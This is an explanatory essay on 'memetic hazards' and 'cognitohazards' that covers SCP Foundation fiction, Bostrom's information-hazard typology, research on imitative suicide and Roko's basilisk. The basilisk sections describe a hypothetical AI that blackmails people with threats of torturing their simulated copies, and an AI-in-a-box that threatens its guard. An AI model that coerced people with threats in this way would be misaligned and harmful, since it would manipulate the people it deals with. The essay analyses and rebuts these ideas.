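# Memetic hazards and cognitohazards: ideas said to be dangerous to know

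## From killer images in fiction to the SCP Foundation's definitions, 1988 to the 2020s

"Memetic hazard" and "cognitohazard" are terms for things that harm people through their minds. They became familiar through the fiction of the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write mock official reports. The reports describe a secret organisation, also called the SCP Foundation, that finds anomalous objects and creatures and locks them away. In this fiction, a memetic hazard is a harmful idea or effect that its carriers pass on to other people, and a cognitohazard is something that harms whoever perceives it.

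Members of rationalist and futurist forums borrowed the words for real ideas that they thought would hurt anyone who learned them. The main forum is LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. There "cognitohazard" largely lost its tie to perception and came to mean information that harms the person who learns it. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument about a future AI that would torture people who had imagined it and failed to help build it. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* defines a "basilisk" in this sense as any information that endangers the people who hear it. The forums took both the monster's name and the idea of deadly information from science fiction.

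### Basilisks and "BLIT"

The basilisk of myth killed with a glance. Science fiction writers replaced the glance with information, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* lists dozens of examples. In Ambrose Bierce's "The Suitable Surroundings" (1889), a story kills its readers. In Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969), a transmission from another galaxy begins as a lesson in symbolic logic and progresses to concepts that destroy any mind intelligent enough to understand them, but seeing it without understanding it does no harm.

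In Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), a riddle somewhere in a mass of data puts people into a coma. Nobody can isolate it for study, because anyone who identifies it succumbs. Cherniak's tentative explanation is that the riddle is "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine", an input that the mind cannot safely process. A Gödel sentence is a statement that a formal system can neither prove nor refute, and a Turing machine is an idealised mathematical model of a computer.

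The British writer David Langford built his short story "BLIT" (*Interzone*, September–October 1988) on the same comparison. A terrorist named Robbo stencils an image called the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood, and people who see it die. He protects himself with "shatter-goggles", which break up his view. When the police catch him, four of them die from looking at the stencil. The survivors cannot charge him with murder because somebody would have to look at the evidence to confirm what it is. Alone in his cell, Robbo recalls the fragments he glimpsed through his goggles. He cannot stop his brain from assembling them, and the complete image kills him.

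Extracts from a secret file interrupt the plot to explain how the image might work. BLIT stands for "Berryman Logical Image Technique", after the AI researcher behind it. One theory in the file is that the Parrot crashes a viewer's brain much as unexpected data can crash a computer program, because the image carries an implicit program that the brain cannot run safely. Little else is known in the story because researchers die studying these images.

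Greg Egan, Ken MacLeod and Charles Stross all acknowledged Langford's idea in their novels. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction rates the story only "mildly influential", which may be fair for the genre as a whole, but some futurists read it early. In January 1998 Stross recommended it on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who hoped to extend human abilities through technology. Another member asked whether he meant something like the Japanese cartoon that had reportedly given thousands of viewers seizures. Anders Sandberg, in *Re: More kemes* (1998), replied that a simple stimulus was unlikely to crash a brain permanently, because brains have to cope with noise and all sorts of stimuli to survive. He accepted that epilepsy set off by flicker was a real possibility. His reply was a few lines of argument with no experiment behind it, but it separates two claims that the stories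 conflate: that a sensory signal can disturb a vulnerable brain, and that some pattern would shut down any brain.

### The SCP Foundation

The SCP Foundation began in 2007 with a short anonymous post on the paranormal board of the image forum 4chan. The post described SCP-173, a statue that cannot move while a person is watching it and breaks the necks of people who look away. Imitators followed and set up a wiki in 2008. The present site, hosted on Wikidot, dates from 25 July of that year, according to a letter from its chief administrator reproduced in Know Your Meme's *SCP Foundation*. By August 2013 the site held around 3,000 entries.

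Each entry is a dry institutional report. It lists the thing's number, a class for how hard it is to contain, the containment procedures ("SCP" stands for "special containment procedures"), a description, and often a log of experiments or accidents. The format suits dangerous knowledge because the report is itself information, and its fictional compilers have to decide what to leave out. In the SCP Wiki's glossary, "data expunged" marks material that staff have permanently deleted, typically because the information itself is a hazard, and a "containment breach" can consist solely of information leaking out.

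The "memetic" in "memetic hazard" comes from biology. Richard Dawkins introduced the meme in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a unit of culture that copies itself as genes do. His examples, in the passage that *Memetics* quotes, include tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots, which spread from brain to brain by imitation. On this account, a meme needs only to be good at getting copied, and it may help its carriers, harm them or do neither. By 1987 one writer on memes was already calling the mass death at Jonestown the result of a "memetic plague". According to *What happened to memetics*, the theory was popular in the 1990s but then lost its appeal to scientists, and its journal closed in 2005. The SCP writers therefore adopted the vocabulary just as researchers were abandoning it. In their stories, a memetic effect is a concept that spreads far better than an ordinary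 meme and may do strange things to the people it reaches.

### Four tests for a dangerous thing

SCP contributors define their terms in the glossary and, more strictly, in the SCP Wiki's guide to tagging stories by subject. The guide's tests amount to four questions. Does perceiving the thing trigger its effect? Does merely knowing that it exists trigger the effect? Can the people affected pass the effect on without the original? Does the thing suppress knowledge of itself?

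Suppose first that anyone who looks at the painting loses the ability to read for an hour, but a clerk who has only seen it listed in the inventory is unaffected. The painting is then a cognitohazard, which the glossary defines as an object that is dangerous to perceive with any of the senses but has no anomalous effect on people who are only told about it. The tagging guide is broader because the effect need not be harmful, so a painting that cured headaches on sight would also get the tag.

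If people instead lost the ability to read by learning that the painting exists, it would be an infohazard. The inventory line would be enough to affect the clerk, and if she warned a colleague, it would affect him too.

An effect is memetic when the information itself is infectious and spreads without exposure to the original object. In a memetic version of the painting that harms only people who look at it, viewers also feel an urge to sketch the blue door. Anyone who sees a sketch loses the ability to read and starts sketching too, so the outbreak continues even if staff burn the painting. Memetic effects differ only slightly from infohazards, because anyone who can talk can spread an infohazard, and contributors may use both tags on one story.

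The fourth version differs from the first only in what people lose. Those who look at the painting can still read, but they forget the painting, and guards leave the room unable to say what hangs there. That makes the painting antimemetic, and it is still a cognitohazard under the guide because looking at it triggers the effect. The glossary defines an antimeme more broadly, as any idea that by its nature discourages or prevents people from spreading it. By that definition, antimemes are common in real life and include passwords, shameful secrets and long strings of random digits.

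The distinctions matter inside the fiction because each kind of hazard calls for a different defence. Foundation staff wear goggles that detect visual cognitohazards and blot them out. Goggles don't work against ideas, so staff also have "countermemes", which work like a vaccine, and drugs called amnestics, which erase memories. Against antimemes, they take a drug that strengthens memory. A sign on the door describing the first painting protects people who read it, but a sign describing the second harms them. When forum users warn each other of a "cognitohazard", they usually mean something like the second painting, where a warning has to be vague to be safe.

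### How SCP authors use the words

Antimemes are known mostly through the work of one contributor, qntm, the pen name of the British writer Sam Hughes. Metacast's *SCP-055* (2019) credits qntm with the early entry with that number, about an object that people forget as soon as they stop observing it. Researchers can remember only facts about what it is not. qntm developed the idea into a cycle of stories about the Foundation's Antimemetics Division, whose staff fight enemies that nobody can remember. People forget the division too. In the episode that *We didn't write this* reprints, senior officials take its chief, Marion Wheeler, for a spy, and one of them tells her that no such division exists.

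The cycle found an audience outside the wiki. In *What you can't remember will definitely hurt you*, Siddiquee describes discovering it through a short film of one of the stories. qntm published it as a book, *There Is No Antimemetics Division*, in 2021, and a commercial publisher released a rewritten edition without the SCP names in 2025.

The chief enemy in the cycle is SCP-3125, a vast complex of ideas that is invading human thought from outside reality. According to the report on it reproduced in *The Escapee*, anyone who forms a full mental picture of SCP-3125 becomes visible to it. It then destroys that person and anyone who thinks in similar ways, which always includes the whole research team and often parents and children. The attack also wipes out all knowledge of itself. People can safely record the facts only inside one sealed room, and a true written description outside it would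 be, in the report's words, "a lethal cognitohazard".

By the glossary's definitions, "cognitohazard" is the wrong word here. Understanding the description kills the reader, and hearing the same facts read aloud would too, so the text should be called an infohazard. The distinction would disappear if reading a page counted as perceiving an object, as a defender of qntm could argue, because every written infohazard would then be a cognitohazard too.

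qntm is in good company. A 2016 entry, which the dictionary page *Definition of "cognitohazard"* quotes, has a "cognitohazard" that reaches people through "visual, auditory or informational contact". Even the glossary slips. It defines a "memetic kill agent" as a memetic hazard that kills anyone exposed to it without protection, and then, in the next breath but one, calls the most famous example a cognitohazard. That example is a picture guarding a secret file. It kills intruders who see it, and nothing in the definition requires it to spread from one victim to the next. The definitions are best taken as a guide for taggers, which authors follow when it suits the story.

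The picture is called a "Berryman-Langford" kill agent, after the inventor in "BLIT" and the story's author, as the glossary acknowledges. In a later SCP Wiki entry, *SCP-9001*, a Dr Berryman and a Dr Langford search a family of fractals, which are patterns that repeat at ever smaller scales, for images that can make viewers dizzy, knock them unconscious or kill them. The entry follows the glossary's definitions strictly. When Berryman shows her colleagues part of a dangerous image and somebody worries about picturing the rest, she tells them not to worry, because if imagining it were enough "it'd be an infohazard". In "BLIT", by contrast, Robbo dies in his cell from a picture he has pieced together in memory.

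Later in the same story, Berryman tells Langford that there have always been "non-anomalous" cognitohazards, such as war photography, propaganda and pornography. By then the word covers anything that strongly affects people when they see it and no longer implies anything supernatural.

### The age of the words

The phrase "memetic hazard" is probably older than the SCP site, though forum users have sometimes supposed it arose there. Sandberg, the sceptic of the 1998 exchange, later designed a set of mock warning signs for future technologies. In *Warning Signs for Tomorrow*, he captioned one of them "Memetic hazards: a black light bulb to represent really bad ideas". He added that there is a fine line between stopping viral bad ideas and censorship.

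The surviving copy of his text is undated, but several pages that link to the signs are dated. Readers discussed the signs at Schneier on Security (2006) on 20 October 2006, and two days later Stevenson (2006), in *Warning Signs for Tomorrow*, and Third Bit's *And I Thought I Worried a Lot* (2006) linked to them. None of these people mentions the black light bulb, but one Schneier reader quotes a sentence about losing one's internet connection that matches the undated copy almost word for word. The captions therefore likely already had their present wording, and "memetic hazard" was probably in print some months before the first SCP post. Sandberg may not have coined the phrase, and there is no evidence that SCP writers took it from him.

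It is unclear when "cognitohazard" was first used. In the discussion thread *Caution, future ahead* (2006), two people admired a sign of Sandberg's labelled "Cognitive Hazard", a different term, and one of them predicted that the sign would become a common forum avatar. The dictionary's oldest quotation is the entry from 2016, but that date reflects what its editors happened to collect. Earlier SCP entries might settle the question, but their history is incomplete. TV Tropes' *Recap Index* notes that the authorship and original dates of several were lost when the wiki changed hosts in July 2008.

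## Bostrom's typology of harms from true information, 2009 to 2011

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was cataloguing real hazards while SCP contributors were inventing fictional ones. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The people he thanked for comments included Sandberg, who had designed the "memetic hazards" warning sign.

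A draft of *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) was online by 22 December 2009, months before Roko posted his basilisk argument, so Bostrom was not responding to it. The draft already gave the same definition, under a line from Ecclesiastes: "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow".

### The limits of the definition

Bostrom leaves out false information because many of its harms are obvious, such as those of believing that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He also leaves out orders, such as a dictator's "Invade that country!", because they do harm by commanding people rather than informing them.

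An information hazard is a risk of harm, and the harm may never happen. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology that turns out to be safe. Publishing the paper was still an information hazard. The group adds that there should be some specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise the term would cover all biological research.

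Bostrom says he is not trying to work out how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His catalogue includes both the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb and the ending of a film. Fitting one of his types is therefore no evidence that an idea is dangerous enough to worry about.

### Two ways of sorting hazards

Bostrom sorts information hazards twice, by how the information travels and by what it does. He distinguishes six modes of transfer:

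- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be enough to set a capable team to work.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. If a government talks mainly about defending itself against viral attacks, its enemies may conclude that viruses are the weapon to look into.
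- A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, such as a bad role model.
- A signaling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person doing it. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, because working on it would make them look like cranks too.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation. A vivid description can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

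The second classification has more than twenty types in six groups. One adversarial risk is that a burglar learns when a house will be empty. One risk to social organisation and markets is that used-car buyers, who know less than sellers, offer too little for good cars. The other four groups cover irrationality and error, damage to valuable states of mind and activities, failures and misuse of computer systems, and the side effects of technological progress.

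In one of Bostrom's examples, a group would be safer with less true information, even though each member reasons sensibly from it. Hundreds of fans driving to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a two-thirds chance of remembering the way correctly. If the first two cars take the same road, the third driver should follow them even if he remembers the other one, because two memories outweigh his own. Everyone behind him reasons likewise. Bostrom puts the chance that all of them get lost, and the festival is cancelled, at one in nine (1/3 × 1/3), which is the chance that the first two drivers both err. Once those two have agreed, the chance that they are wrong is one in five, since they are four times as likely to agree on the correct road as on the wrong one. In thick fog, drivers could not see the car in front and would rely on their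 own memories. About two-thirds of the fans would arrive, and the rest could follow the sound of the music.

### Harms to the person who knows

Forum users call information that harms the person who knows it a "cognitohazard". Bostrom has no single class for such information, and examples of it fall under at least eight of his types, in three of his six groups. Convergence Analysis found no established name for it and suggested "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards".

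Two of the eight are adversarial. A commitment hazard arises when learning something weakens a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Blackmail, for example, can't work on someone who hasn't heard the threat. Roko's argument casts a future AI as a blackmailer of this kind. A knowing-too-much hazard makes the knower a target. When Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who had declined to sign the false certificate were later sentenced to death in an allegedly unrelated trial and executed. In both types, the harm depends on someone else having a reason to act on what the victim knows.

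Four types depend on human weakness. A recovering alcoholic who reads a loving description of a great wine faces a temptation hazard. Role model hazards involve gradually imitating other people, even those known to be bad examples. Biasing hazards contribute to errors of judgement. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, although the wheel was plainly irrelevant. Neuropsychological hazards arise from the way human brains are built and would not affect a more idealised mind. Bostrom mentions Medusa and the evil eye, then gives photosensitive epilepsy as a real example of a sensation causing harm.

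The last two types concern well-being directly. Bostrom's main example of a psychological reaction hazard is a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her of his death arrives soon, she spends her last days in despair, but if it is delayed, she dies in peace. A spoiler is a much milder hazard of the same type. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news so that he could watch a football match later without knowing the score, but his grandfather, who had seen it live, always dropped hints.

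A belief-constituted value hazard exists if knowing or not knowing something is itself part of how well a life goes, apart from any distress. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, then someone who wants not to know a certain fact becomes worse off by learning it, even if she feels fine. Conversely, some moral theories hold that it is bad to live in ignorance of what matters most to you, and on those theories the mother might be better off with the letter, despite her despair. Bostrom accepts this. He calls the letter a hazard because of the suffering it would cause, but does not claim that anyone should hide it.

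### Bob and the sea water

Bostrom's ideological hazard also often harms the knower. In his example, Bob believes that everything in a certain scripture is literally true, and he does whatever it tells him to do. He does not know that it contains the sentence "Thou shalt drink sea water". If someone accurately tells him about the sentence, Bob harms himself by obeying it.

This makes the restriction to true information much weaker than it looks. Almost any harmful falsehood can be turned into a true report that a book contains it or that somebody believes it. Bob is harmed because he combines the report with a false belief about the scripture, and a reader without that belief could study the verse safely. Similarly, a frightening argument that works only on people who already accept its premises could be a hazard to them even if it were a bad argument, and the remedy might be to correct the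 premises.

### Bostrom's types and the SCP tests

If one ignores the requirement that the effect be supernatural, the SCP tests for perception, knowledge and spread work on real cases too.

| Case | Bostrom's type | SCP category | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail threat | Commitment hazard | Infohazard, for the target | No |
| Sea-water verse | Ideological hazard | Infohazard, for believers | If Bob preaches it |
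| Film spoiler | Spoiler hazard | Infohazard | If the hearer repeats it |
| Flashing cartoon | Neuropsychological hazard | Cognitohazard | No |
| Report of a celebrity's suicide | Role model hazard | Infohazard, for vulnerable people | Possibly, between friends |

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, a condition the SCP tests don't impose. Yet some of his own examples fit it poorly. A flashing light is neither true nor false, and the story that gave imitative suicide its name is a novel. He seems to use "information" loosely for anything that reaches the mind through the senses.

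SCP distinguishes cognitohazards from infohazards by whether the harm comes through perception, a distinction Bostrom does not make. His neuropsychological type includes both flicker, which a person has to see, and the finding that too much knowledge can impair some kinds of memory. His closest equivalent is the evocation hazard, in which the danger comes from how information is presented rather than from the information itself.

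Bostrom also has no type for information that makes its carriers pass it on, as a memetic hazard does. SCP contributors have not always treated spread as a separate category. An older guide, the SCP Wiki's *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms*, treats memetic effects as a sub-class of cognitohazards. It also defines an infohazard as something "dangerous to know about", which is about the closest the fiction comes to a general term for information that harms the people who know it. Bostrom's "information hazard" is far wider. It includes the blueprint for a bomb, because readers could use it to harm other people. The blueprint fits none of the SCP definitions, since reading it does nothing to the reader.

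### Photosensitive seizures

Two of Bostrom's types of harm to the knower have solid real examples. One is a 1997 episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* in which an explosion flashed like a strobe light. The cartoon had come up on the Extropians list in 1998, when Sandberg doubted that any image could permanently crash a brain. By Bostrom's account, ambulances took 685 children to hospital and 5–10% of viewers had mild symptoms. Nobody reported long-term damage. Bostrom also mentions at least one malicious attempt to trigger seizures online, apparently without much success.

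These numbers support Sandberg's answer. Broadcasting a flickering image to a whole country can put hundreds of children in hospital in an evening. But most viewers noticed nothing, and there is no sign that a stronger pattern would have harmed the rest. The light itself also caused the harm, so people can safely read about the episode.

Some viewers with mild symptoms may have had mass hysteria, in which symptoms spread among people who expect or witness them. If so, the broadcast combined a cognitohazard with something closer to a memetic hazard. Bostrom does not estimate how many viewers were affected in each way.

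### Imitation after reports of suicide

Bostrom's other strong case is the "Werther effect", a rise in suicides after one is publicized. The name comes from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero takes his own life. Bostrom writes that a wave of suicides among young men then swept Europe. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, writing only that there are indications the book influenced a number of people.

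Better evidence comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), in which Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled studies that counted suicides before and after news reports. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). General reporting on suicide had no clear effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise, with an interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise.

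The 13% figure comes from 14 studies, all observational because researchers can't randomly assign celebrity deaths. Their results varied widely, and studies that found no effect seem to have gone unpublished, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. In an earlier tally of 55 studies, only 36% found an increase, though the tally took little account of study quality. Even so, a rise in suicides of several per cent across a whole population is a serious harm, and imitative suicide is the best-documented case of deadly information in Bostrom's catalogue.

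Stories of coping appear to do the opposite. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom others persuade not to take his own life. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled six randomised trials with 569 vulnerable participants. Those given a personal story of recovery had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than those given unrelated material. The difference was small (0.22 standard deviations, interval 0.04 to 0.39), and the follow-up lasted at most four weeks. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help. A newer experiment with posts by influencers, *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025), found fewer suicidal thoughts and a stronger intention to seek help.

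These trials measured thoughts rather than deaths. The evidence on deaths is only observational, but it is consistent with the trials' results. According to *Is the narrative the message?*, suicides fell over time after reports that featured coping, rose after reports with harmful features and changed little after reports with neither. The paper also cites a song by the rapper Logic whose title was the phone number of an American crisis line. Calls to the line increased greatly, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed the song most on social media.

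It is less certain whether suicidal behaviour also spreads from person to person. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* compares it to an infection, whose spread depends on how many people can transmit it and how many are susceptible. The National Elf Service's *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of about a million people by Gavan and colleagues. Those who knew of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among friends or peers had 2.77 times the odds of being suicidal themselves. The link was strongest between friends and not significant for acquaintances, and there was no link with death by suicide. Only seven of the studies were of good quality. Most questioned people only once, so they cannot separate the influence of one friend on another from the tendency of people with similar troubles to become friends.

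The practical lesson for editors is to change how they report suicide, not to stop mentioning it. Guidelines in many countries discourage sensational and detailed accounts and encourage stories of coping. Scotti Requena and colleagues found that reporting improved in several respects after such guidelines appeared. Only three studies had looked at suicides rather than reporting, too few to tell whether the guidelines save lives.

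### Bostrom's cautions

Bostrom is also wary of suppressing information. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information outweigh the harm and ignorance has its own dangers. When a response is needed, it can be mild. People who fear spoilers can stop reading reviews, and when information distracts or biases people, presenting it in a better format may be enough.

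Bostrom says that some ideological hazards come from having only part of the information, and that supplying the rest may remove the danger. This applies to Bob. If a friend hides the verse from him, he is still at risk if someone else reads it aloud. Explaining what sea water does to the body, or why the scripture might be wrong, could protect him permanently.

He also points out that rules restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on officials who owe their status to their access to secrets. Such officials easily come to see publication as a threat to national security. Outsiders therefore have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on keeping their dealings secret.

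Bostrom does not settle how far societies should restrict dangerous knowledge. They might choose more carefully which research to promote and which to impede, or they might keep inquiry free and accept the harms. He notes that the best argument for uncompromising openness may itself rest on an information hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions could erode fragile norms of truthfulness.

Clumsy suppression can also backfire. An enemy who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and study it harder. *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book in Bostrom's opinion, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The 2009 draft already contained this warning, before LessWrong banned discussion of Roko's basilisk.

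## Roko's basilisk and the ban on LessWrong, 2010 to 2015

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was a respected contributor and an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the non-profit behind the forum. The institute hoped someone would build a superintelligent AI that acted on human values before anybody built one that did not.

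Roko had written the day before about altruists who feel guilty for neglecting their families while they give to the cause. His new post suggested that a benevolent AI, once it existed, might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. He wrote that the future could be pleasant for everyone who had ignored the subject and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". He added that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about this.

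Roko also proposed a way to avoid the AI's punishment. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko thought that a donor who firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research would meet the AI's demands for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

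### The argument step by step

The post is dense and takes much of LessWrong's thinking for granted. Its argument needs five claims:

1. A benevolent superintelligence will probably exist one day, and it would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
2. It could reach people who failed to help, even after their deaths, by running simulations accurate enough to count as them.
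3. Some people alive today can predict how it will behave.
4. It would carry out a threat that nobody ever made, because being that kind of AI would get it built sooner.
5. The threat can only influence people who have thought of it, so the AI would punish only them.

The last claim makes the argument a basilisk, since by explaining the danger Roko would be exposing his readers to it.

Roko's basilisk involves a threat that nobody made. The idea comes from a dispute in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory. But if the other player is an exact copy of you,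 the copy will do whatever you do, so you will both get $10 or both get $1. Under causal decision theory, defecting is still rational, because your choice does not cause the copy's.

Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every accurate copy or prediction of itself. Such an agent cooperates with its copy, even one living in another century. LessWrong users call such arrangements "acausal trade" because each side acts on a prediction of the other without exchanging messages.

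Roko applied the same reasoning to threats. If you can accurately predict a future AI's policy, the AI's choice of policy also determines what you predict today. In March 2010, Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, had already described "acausal blackmail" as an implication of Yudkowsky's theory.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told Roko, in capitals, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said the obvious policy was to accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, though he conceded that nobody had proved this formally. He banned the post because it could give people "horrible nightmares" and give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out their threats. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to attract such a threat knew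 the necessary detail, and he was not sure that he knew it himself.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki that is often hostile to LessWrong. He wrote in his deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case".

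Some press accounts confuse Roko's words with Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky began his comment by quoting Roko's sentence about the person with nightmares, and IFLScience prints that sentence as Yudkowsky's own. The mistake makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it presents an intern's remark about an anonymous colleague as testimony from the founder.

The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators also removed later discussions, mostly counterarguments. Roko deleted everything he had written and left the site. When he briefly returned some months later, he wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." Another user threatened to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely every time a moderator censored a post, by sending bloggers emails that might lead to harmful regulation. Yudkowsky did not give in to this blackmail.

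### How the idea became famous

For some months people called it "the Forbidden Post". A commenter had compared it to the deadly image in "BLIT", and in early 2011 a user named it "Roko's basilisk". RationalWiki became the main public source because LessWrong did not allow discussion of it. The name began trending on Google only in late 2012. A June 2014 thread on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, repeated RationalWiki's account. A month later, the magazine Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

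When LessWrong lifted the ban, Rob Bensinger tried to correct the record in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). He pointed out that other users had promptly rejected the argument, and that Slate had described them as "freaked out" without establishing how many, if any, believed it. He also denied that Roko was trying to frighten people into donating. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted to change the design of the planned AI so that it could not threaten people trying to reduce risks.

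Bensinger is right about Roko's aim, and he found no example of anyone using the argument to raise money. But he summarizes Roko as arguing against ever building such an AI, which leaves out the lottery scheme, a plan for satisfying the AI cheaply.

The ban very probably made the idea famous. RationalWiki notes that people often posted silly extrapolations of LessWrong's ideas, and that other users nearly always voted them down and forgot them. Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you", a roughly comparable post from February 2010, describes an AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of the person guarding it. Nobody banned that post, and few people outside the forum have heard of it. Yudkowsky later called removing Roko's post "a huge mistake". A commenter in *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about a webcomic that had mentioned the basilisk, said Yudkowsky should have used Roko's post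 as a teaching moment.

This does not prove that suppression usually backfires, because, as a commenter on Bensinger's post observed, people hear only about the censorship that fails. He said that a bot on Reddit had removed every post about Tesla from a large technology forum for over a year before anyone noticed. Bostrom's 2009 draft had warned that clumsy suppression attracts attention, and Yudkowsky's was very clumsy. He publicly shouted at a well-known user and then deleted a discussion that many people had already read.

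The ban cannot explain all of the idea's later fame, because a threat that you incur by reading about it is a good story in its own right. The musician Grimes put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 video, and in 2018 a joke about that character brought her together with Elon Musk. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on a sceptics' blog network, described the basilisk as "basically a meme" for mocking LessWrong. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) opens by supposing that readers may have heard of it. Critics still hold the ban against Yudkowsky, as in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a hostile blog post that mentions his book on the dangers of AI.

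### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot cause it to have been built sooner. Punishment would only use up resources, so an AI that followed causal decision theory would not do it. Roko's argument requires an AI that sticks to a policy of punishment because people's predictions of that policy influenced them before the AI existed. Even for that AI, the policy works only against people who would give in to the threat.

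Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that a reader's help is worth 100 units to the AI and that punishing a reader costs it 1 unit. The AI's gains and losses are then:

| AI's policy | Reader who would give in | Reader who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Punish those who don't help | +100 | −1 |
| Punish nobody | 0 | 0 |

The AI gains 100 by threatening a reader who would give in, and it never has to punish that reader, because they have helped. It loses 1 by punishing a reader who refuses, and gains nothing. If it can tell which readers would refuse, it has no reason to threaten them, so refusing is the safe policy.

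An AI that could not tell which readers would give in might threaten everybody. With these numbers, the AI would gain from this if more than one reader in 101 gave in. But such an AI could hardly run a simulation accurate enough to count as a particular reader, which the argument also requires.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, reaches the same result in a simpler case. A blackmailer who can predict Fiona's behaviour considers demanding $1,000 from her. He foresees that she would refuse, since paying would make her a tempting target, so he leaves her alone. Other decision theories offer less protection. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a researcher who has read an AI's source code can get money out of it because it follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choices as evidence about the world.

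A more basic problem is that nobody today can know what the AI's policy will be. In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky pointed out that a blackmailing AI would prefer people to believe the threat without its having to carry it out. In the table, the AI collects 100 from a frightened reader whether or not it intends to punish anyone. Since the reader can't tell a real threat from a bluff, the AI gains nothing by intending to follow through. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even on purpose.

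He had also remarked in the original discussion that one could just as easily imagine an opposing AI, which might punish people for helping the first. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a Christian because the possible reward and punishment are infinite, since some other god might punish people for doing so. The anthropologist Beth Singler named her article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* after this resemblance. Roko accepted in 2020 that the objection defeats his argument.

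The objection alone is less decisive than it seems, because if the first AI were even slightly more likely than its rival, a large enough punishment would still give people a reason to obey it. But nobody has good grounds for saying which is more likely, so a frightened reader cannot tell whether helping would increase or reduce the danger.

The claim about simulations is doubtful too. A reader who does not regard a future copy as herself has much less to fear from its torture, so the AI's threat is weaker. Charles Stross, the novelist who had recommended "BLIT" on the Extropians list, questioned whether people today would be responsible at all. If the AI came about through repeated improvements to a simpler program, they would have played only a remote part in its existence. Punishing them, he wrote, would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her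 descendants would do.

### Yudkowsky's case for caution

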